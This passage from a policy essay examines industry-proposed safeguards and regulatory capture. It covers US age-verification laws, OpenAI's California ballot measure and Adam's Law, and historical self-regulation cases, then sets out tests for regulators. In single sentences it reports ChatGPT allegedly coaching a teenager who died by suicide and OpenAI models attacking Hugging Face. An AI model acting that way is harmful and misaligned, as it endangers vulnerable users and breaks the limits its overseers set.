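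The appeals court disagreed. Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, reported in late May that the court had temporarily let Texas enforce the law. On 4 June, the Fifth Circuit's order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) replaced that permission with one that lasts for the whole appeal. Two of the three judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. American courts review limits on commercial speech less strictly, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and its aim of protecting children. The third judge joined the result but not the reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026).

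The June and July orders decided only whether Texas could enforce the law while the appeal was pending. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself in August. Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, reported that the outcome could depend on the legal definition of an app store.

Utah has moved more slowly. CCIA sued there in February 2026 and later dropped the case, and legislators postponed the law from May 2026 to 2027 to see how technology companies would respond, according to Deseret News (2026).

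California has spread the duties more widely. AB 1043, as passed in 2025, requires phone and computer operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and, from 2027, to pass an age range to apps. It requires no document or face scan, so the age range is accurate only if that person entered the true age. On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users out (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). So in California, Meta's argument that age should be checked elsewhere did not free it from responsibility for what children find on Instagram.

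### Is the app store the right place to check?

A single age check would spare a teenager with ten apps from proving their age to ten companies, each of which could leak the evidence. It would also help small developers, who may have no reliable way to check ages themselves, and let parents give or refuse consent in one place.

Separate checks also give a child more chances to pass as an adult. If a 16-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, the chance of passing at least one would be 89%. In practice the checks would not be independent, because software that overestimates someone's age once will tend to do so again. But with a single check by the app store, a child mistaken for an adult would be treated as an adult in every app.

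App store age checks also miss some users. People can reach Instagram and ChatGPT through a browser without downloading an app, and children borrow their parents' phones, which are signed in to adult accounts. Services that rely on the store's signal would still need another check for these users.

Opponents care more about who is responsible after the check. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) complained that Apple would do the paperwork for Meta's harmful products while Meta faced "zero accountability". That overstates the case, at least for the Texas law, which gives developers duties. An age signal could increase Meta's legal exposure, because the company could no longer claim it didn't know a user was 13. But once a parent has approved Instagram, Meta could point to that approval when something goes wrong. A 15-year-old with a parent's consent would also see the same feed as before.

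The theory that companies seek rules to raise their rivals' costs fits Meta's campaign less well than SawStop's. Meta competes with Google for advertising and with Apple in messaging, but an age check in an app store would not make Google's ads or Apple's messages much more expensive to supply. A simpler benefit to Meta is that other companies would pay for a check that governments might otherwise require of Meta, and would take the blame for mistakes. A regulator could keep most of the benefit of a single check by accepting the store's signal while still holding each app responsible for how it treats the children identified.

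### OpenAI and the ballot measure

OpenAI's proposal came after its critics failed to get a chatbot safety bill signed into law. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have required companion chatbots to meet basic safety requirements before companies could offer them to minors. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed the bill that October because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

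Common Sense then planned a California ballot measure with stricter rules, and OpenAI prepared a competing one. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, and that under both proposals the measure with more votes would prevail. On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

According to Common Sense Media (2026), the merged measure would have required companies to distinguish children from adults and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and prohibited chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors. This was considerably more than OpenAI alone had offered. But the measure left enforcement to the state's attorney general, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) complained that it would limit families' ability to sue.

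Other child safety groups objected too. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter arguing that the measure's focus on "severe harms" left out emotional distress caused by chatbots. John Bennett of CITED, one of the groups behind the letter, pointed out that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure after voters approved it. A company that expects stricter rules later would benefit greatly from this requirement, even if it accepts real duties now. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense, described the deal as a practical way to get most of what he wanted.

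OpenAI also paid for the campaign. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report of the pledge and adds that the coalition behind the measure did not mention OpenAI's role when it asked other groups for support. Some participants told the San Francisco Standard that they had not known about it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state in January, names the company as a sponsor of the coalition, so the funding wasn't legally secret, but a group deciding whether to support the measure is unlikely to search state filings first.

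In February OpenAI decided not to go ahead. Fairplay (2026), one of the groups opposing the measure, welcomed the decision. In March a coalition that included EPIC was still asking the company to withdraw the measure fully.

### Adam's Law

The legislature then wrote its own law, SB 1119, one of the four bills OpenAI endorsed in September 2026. It is informally called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, describes sometimes heated negotiations that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon.

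| | Ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Required | Required |
| Advertising to children | Banned | Limited |
| Time limits for minors | Parents could set them | Required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Liability for failing to take reasonable measures |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature | Ordinary majority |

If OpenAI meant to prevent a stricter law, it failed, since the final law is easier to amend and exposes companies to more liability. But it may have influenced the details. It told legislators that chatbots differ from social media because they have no continuous scroll, and its letter to Newsom praised the bill for recognising the difference. The distinction is reasonable, but it also helped keep OpenAI's product out of the restrictions on addictive feeds. Forlini's sources would not say which points had caused the most argument.

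The costs also fall unevenly. OpenAI already had age prediction, and it launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, shortly before the bill passed, according to Gizmodo. A start-up has to build or buy the same things, an objection the American Innovators Network made in the California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Start-ups that serve only adults may be able to avoid these costs, because Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law on the ground that it does not allow users under 18. That exemption protects children only to the extent that a company enforces its age limit.

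### Whether the checks protect children

American app-store laws are too new to have shown any effect on children. Texas has been able to enforce its law only since the spring of 2026, and Utah's has not begun. The Fifth Circuit thought age verification would probably advance the state's interest in protecting children, but its order cites reports of harm inside apps, not measurements of whether age checks reduce it.

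State laws for pornography sites have a longer record. After states required these sites to check ages, Google searches fell for a large site that complied and rose for a rival that did not and for VPNs, which can hide a user's location. The search data show that some people evaded the checks, but not how many of them were children, because the data also cover adults.

Australia and Britain have gone further, although both retreated from age-verification plans in 2023 over privacy and security concerns, as Fortune reported. Britain has required age checks for online pornography since July 2025, and Australia has barred children under 16 from social media since December 2025. Closed accounts and completed checks show that companies are complying, but to find out whether children are safer, researchers would have to measure what the children saw and did afterwards, including on services that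 ignored the rules.

Chatbot safeguards that switch on only for minors would not help adults who have suicidal thoughts. EPIC cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about such thoughts, and many of them must be adults.

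## How a regulator could tell the difference

The table compares the offers on the same four questions.

| Offer | Did harm fall in real use? | Who paid? | What did it displace? | Who controlled the technology or test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-tar cigarettes | No | Smokers | Quitting, more than any law | Tobacco researchers designed the official test |
| Seat belt interlock | Probably, until Congress banned it | Car buyers | Airbags, for two years | Any carmaker could build it |
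| State belt laws | Yes | Motorists, with carmakers funding the campaign | Nearly the airbag rule | State governments |
| CFC substitutes | Yes, but HFCs warm the climate | Refrigerant users and small producers | Possibly a faster American phase-out | A few large producers, while government scientists measured ozone |
| Unocal's gasoline research | Probably; the dispute was about price | Refiners and drivers | Nothing | Unocal, through patents |
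| SawStop's saw | Yes, on saws that have it | Its buyers; under a rule, rivals and their customers too | Nothing | SawStop, through patents |
| AdChoices | Hardly | Advertisers, very little | Possibly a Do Not Track law | Advertising trade groups |
| AI content marking | Unknown | AI companies | Possibly earlier duties for platforms | AI companies, with Google's detector covering several |
| Safety tests for advanced AI | Unknown | AI developers | Little so far; OpenAI's 2025 request failed | Mostly the developers |
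| Age checks | Unknown | App stores or chatbot makers | Little so far; OpenAI dropped its ballot measure | App stores or chatbot makers |

The belt laws are hard to judge because carmakers campaigned for them to escape the airbag rule, but the country ended up with both belt laws and airbags. If Dole had suspended the rule until the states acted, instead of giving them a deadline, the same campaign might have kept airbags out of cars for years.

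SawStop's safeguard worked, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission never established how many injuries the newer blade guards already prevent or what SawStop would have charged for licences. Whether dropping the table saw rule was a mistake depends on both.

Safety tests for advanced AI pose a different problem, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard halves that. The chance of five years without a disaster would be about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it. Five such years are therefore almost no evidence that the safeguard works, so regulators have to study near misses, such as the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, and check whether the tests gave any warning.

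A regulator usually has to decide before the answers in the table are known. The following questions can reveal some of them earlier.

### Did the company adopt the measure before asking others to?

Ford promoted the interlock as a substitute for airbags before anyone had studied whether it worked. If regulators had first asked Ford to sell a few thousand cars with the device, they would probably have learned how much owners hated it before every new car had one.

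Low-tar cigarettes would have passed this test and misled the regulator, since companies sold them voluntarily because worried smokers bought them. As in Denicolò's signalling model, adopting first is informative only if the company gives up something it would not give up for a useless remedy. So the regulator should also ask what the company gave up by adopting first.

A company can game the test by putting the safeguard on one minor product, or by adopting it shortly before it expects a rule. A regulator can make both harder by asking what share of the company's sales includes the safeguard and whether the company can withdraw it.

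The test can also be unfair to companies that have good reason to wait. DuPont was still making CFCs when it backed international limits in 1986, and it had no substitute ready to sell. If it had stopped alone, its customers could have bought CFCs from someone else.

### Has someone else measured the harm in real use?

Asking this question about cigarettes would have led regulators to look at smokers' bodies, where the difference between brands almost disappeared, instead of at smoking-machine results. Asking it about AdChoices would have led them to look at the share of ads that went to people who had opted out, which was 0.23%, instead of at the industry's trillion icons a month.

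Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of environmental and safety codes, shows most clearly why an outside comparison is valuable. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Companies graded their own progress, and by 2000 the trade association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could check the results because federal law already required factories to report their toxic releases. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

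Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a report that covered only members would have made the programme look successful. But members improved no faster than other companies. In some analyses they improved more slowly, though that result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

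Companies can game this test by publishing true figures with nothing to compare them to. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. To judge the programme, a regulator would also need to know how much these pollutants changed at similar plants outside it.

An outside auditor is not enough either. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. This may be because an auditor can confirm that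 a company follows its procedures even if those procedures do little to reduce emissions or accidents.

The test can mislead if the outsider measures only one kind of harm. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants and found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. The programme may therefore have made plants safer without reducing their pollution.

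### Who owns the patents, keys and detectors?

If California's air regulator had required a written answer to this question in 1991, Unocal would have had to disclose its patent application or make a false statement on the record. A false statement would have given the state a much stronger case than the one the FTC later built from letters and omissions.

Do Not Track would have passed easily because nobody owned the signal, but it worked only if advertisers chose to honor it. When a safeguard depends on other companies' cooperation, the regulator also needs to know who can ignore it.

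A company can answer a regulator's questions truthfully and still keep control of the technology. SawStop offered one patent to the public and enforced others. Unocal rewrote its patent claims after California had adopted its gasoline standard. Any licensing commitment should therefore cover future patents as well as present ones.

Ownership matters less when buyers have real alternatives, as many users of CFCs did. And some secrecy has a purpose, as with watermark keys.

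### What would the offer replace, and when does it expire?

Dole's rule specified which requirement seat belt laws could replace, what conditions those laws had to meet, and by when. AdChoices, the advertisers' offer, had no end date. To put it in the same form as Dole's rule, the advertisers would have had to say how many people would be able to avoid tracking, and by when.

Even a good deadline is open to lobbying. The company can ask for an extension once the public has lost interest, or present its offer as an addition to the law while its trade association fights the law elsewhere. It can also make an offer that is hard to change, as OpenAI's ballot measure would have been. If a default takes effect automatically, as Dole's did, the company is the one that has to act.

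The American nuclear industry has regulated itself without replacing the federal regulator. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaign groups to discipline members.

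A regulator should compare a company's offer of safety technology with the strongest measure the regulator has the power and the votes to impose. Comparing the offer with a rule that had little chance of passing, such as an ideal law that no legislature was going to adopt, is misleading.

### Which rivals object, and to what?

Rival cigarette makers objected that the smoking machine could not measure the Barclay filter properly, and the courts agreed, while rival saw makers objected mainly to SawStop's patents and the cost of redesigning their saws. The saw makers' objections were a reason to settle the licensing terms before adopting the rule, but they had nothing to do with whether the saw worked.

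Rivals have an incentive to present a complaint about cost as a doubt about the evidence, so the regulator should ask them for data. American agencies already collect comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, while those from civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many and those from trade associations 1.7 times as many.

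Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two are dividing the work, with businesses describing their experience and associations making the legal argument. A regulator who reads only the businesses' comments could therefore underestimate the industry's case.

The study gives less support to the idea that companies flood regulators with their own research. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of the citations to their own organisation's work. Ten of those 38 were businesses, thirteen were civil society organisations and nine were universities. Tran and colleagues counted citations without judging their quality, and could not tell whether the citations influenced regulators. A citation count would also miss a company that holds better data than anyone else but cites nothing.

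Silence from rivals is poor evidence that a safeguard works, because they may share its flaw, as cigarette makers did with ventilation holes.

### Could a performance standard replace the named technology?

A performance standard is only as good as its measure of performance. The Montreal Protocol and the European Union's cap on cigarette tar both let companies choose how to comply, but the cap relied on smoking machines, which were a poor measure of how much tar smokers inhaled.

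Companies can also meet a sound standard with the weakest device that passes, as carmakers planned to do with detachable automatic belts. The regulator can reduce this risk by retesting products after a year or two of use and tightening the requirement if the protection has disappeared.

When nobody can yet measure the result, a performance standard is falsely precise. Requiring a named technology can then be the better choice for a limited time, because an inspector can at least check that it is there.

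### What studies of capture in AI policy add

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, neither lobbying nor a bad law is enough on its own to prove capture. The paper draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and described companies withholding or selecting information in nine.

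Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of these thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer described how a large company could raise its rivals' costs by having its existing practices written into law, so that competitors would have to match them. Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

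These findings suggest that regulators should worry about forestalling at least as much as about laws that protect the market leaders. But the interviews took place before California passed its main AI laws, and the sample was not random. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the industry's own account is missing.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to setting technical standards through an industry consortium, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three periods of AI policymaking. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the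 totals depend heavily on who chooses the articles. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

Recognising capture also takes judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, partly agreed on 44, and had no mechanism in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. One of the mechanisms is "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. The label fits some safeguards, but a regulator must first find out whether the action was meaningful, which is the purpose of the question about real use.

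Agencies need staff who can answer such questions without relying on the company. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for outside researchers and auditors. Most of the experts they consulted doubted that disclosure rules alone would curb industry influence. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, early in the American debate, that no agency was well placed to audit AI systems. A small agency can still ask for adoption dates, patent lists and expiry dates. Measuring harm takes much more skill and money, so extra resources would help most there.

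### If the remedy works, does the motive matter?

An article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing argues that even if Responsible Care began as a defence against regulation, its later development into a programme with compulsory audits was remarkable. More generally, a safety measure can work even if the company offering it is self-interested, and a regulator that rejected every self-interested offer would have few left to consider. Carmakers' motives did not make seat belts less effective, and DuPont's expected profits did not reduce the benefit to the ozone layer of replacing CFCs.

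Motive still helps predict what a company will do later. A company that wants to avoid a stricter rule has little reason to report that its safeguard is failing, or to welcome a better safeguard. Tobacco companies behaved this way with low-tar cigarettes.

A safeguard can also benefit the industry without benefiting the public. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one American chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members gained that protection whether or not they polluted less.

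Regulators can find out what a company would gain if its safeguard failed unnoticed, even though they cannot know its executives' motives. The larger that gain, the more independent measurement they should demand. Motives matter much less if others can measure the harm and the agency can change the rule.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Suspicion can also serve a company's interests. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated American radio, told the federal regulator that the new FM broadcasting would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) describes how the regulator cited these untestable fears when it restricted FM. The public waited well over a decade for the better technology, and RCA profited from it when it arrived.

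Callander and Li explain why an honest regulator might make this mistake. In their model, the firms know how good a new technology is and the regulator doesn't. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves it, so they recommend approval whenever they would win the new market, even if the technology is harmful. The market leader already earns a profit and loses if the new technology is worse than the old one, so the regulator has reason to trust the leader more.

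But the leader recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market. If ten firms are equally likely to have the best product, the leader will win only one time in ten, and so will recommend approval at most that often. A cautious regulator that follows the leader's advice will block many good technologies. The model doesn't apply where regulators can run a small trial or firms can supply hard evidence, which is a good reason to arrange one or the other.

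A temporary approval is one way to do this. Suppose a stricter rule would certainly bring net benefits of $60 million a year, while a company's cheaper safeguard would bring $100 million a year if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The regulator could accept the offer permanently, or accept it for two years, measure the result and impose the stricter rule if the safeguard has failed. The table shows the expected benefits over ten years, in millions of dollars.

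| Chance that the safeguard works | Stricter rule now | Accept permanently | Accept for two years, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 200 | 584 |
| 50% | 600 | 500 | 740 |
| 80% | 600 | 800 | 896 |

Permanently accepting the offer is better than imposing the stricter rule only if the safeguard has more than a 60% chance of working. If the regulator reviews the safeguard after two years, a 23% chance is enough. This assumes that the review correctly determines whether the safeguard works and that the regulator can still impose the stricter rule. If there is only an even chance that it can, the safeguard needs about a 47% chance of working. The regulator can protect itself against losing that option by adopting the stricter rule at the start, with a delayed effective date.

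### Applying the tests to content marking

AI companies began marking images before any law required it, but a regulator can learn little from this because it cost them little. Text marking is more informative because Google and Anthropic did more than the law required and risked losing users. Their choices are fair evidence that companies can afford to mark text.

Nobody has shown that marking reduces deception, and Indicator's audits measured only whether platforms applied labels. A regulator could test this by showing people the same AI-generated posts with and without labels, then asking what they believe. It could also repeat the audits with cropped images, screenshots and images from generators that don't mark their output.

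Control is the weakest point, because the companies hold the keys and decide who may use the text detectors. Regulators could require access for independent testers, published error rates, and outside review of disputed results.

When software companies objected in 2024 to California's short deadlines for reporting watermark failures, legislators dropped the reporting duty. A longer deadline would have addressed the complaint about cost and still given regulators the evidence they need.

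The EU's code names the marking techniques, partly because there is no common measure of success yet. For images, a regulator could instead require a set detection rate after a published list of edits, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Google's own tests suggest that this is achievable for ordinary edits. Text watermarks often fail after modest rewording, so no standard for text would be both achievable and meaningful. Until that improves, providers should at least publish their detection rates.

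Whether marking can replace other duties depends on the harm. Guha and colleagues call a rule mismatched when complying with it would not reduce the harm it targets. Marking is mismatched to sexual deepfakes, so regulators should not accept a label in place of a duty to block and remove them. It is a reasonable partial remedy for election deception if platforms must read the marks and show them. European regulators could accept the code's icon for a fixed period as one step towards meeting a platform's duties under the Digital Services Act, and renew that acceptance only if outside audits find that most AI-generated posts carry a label people understand.
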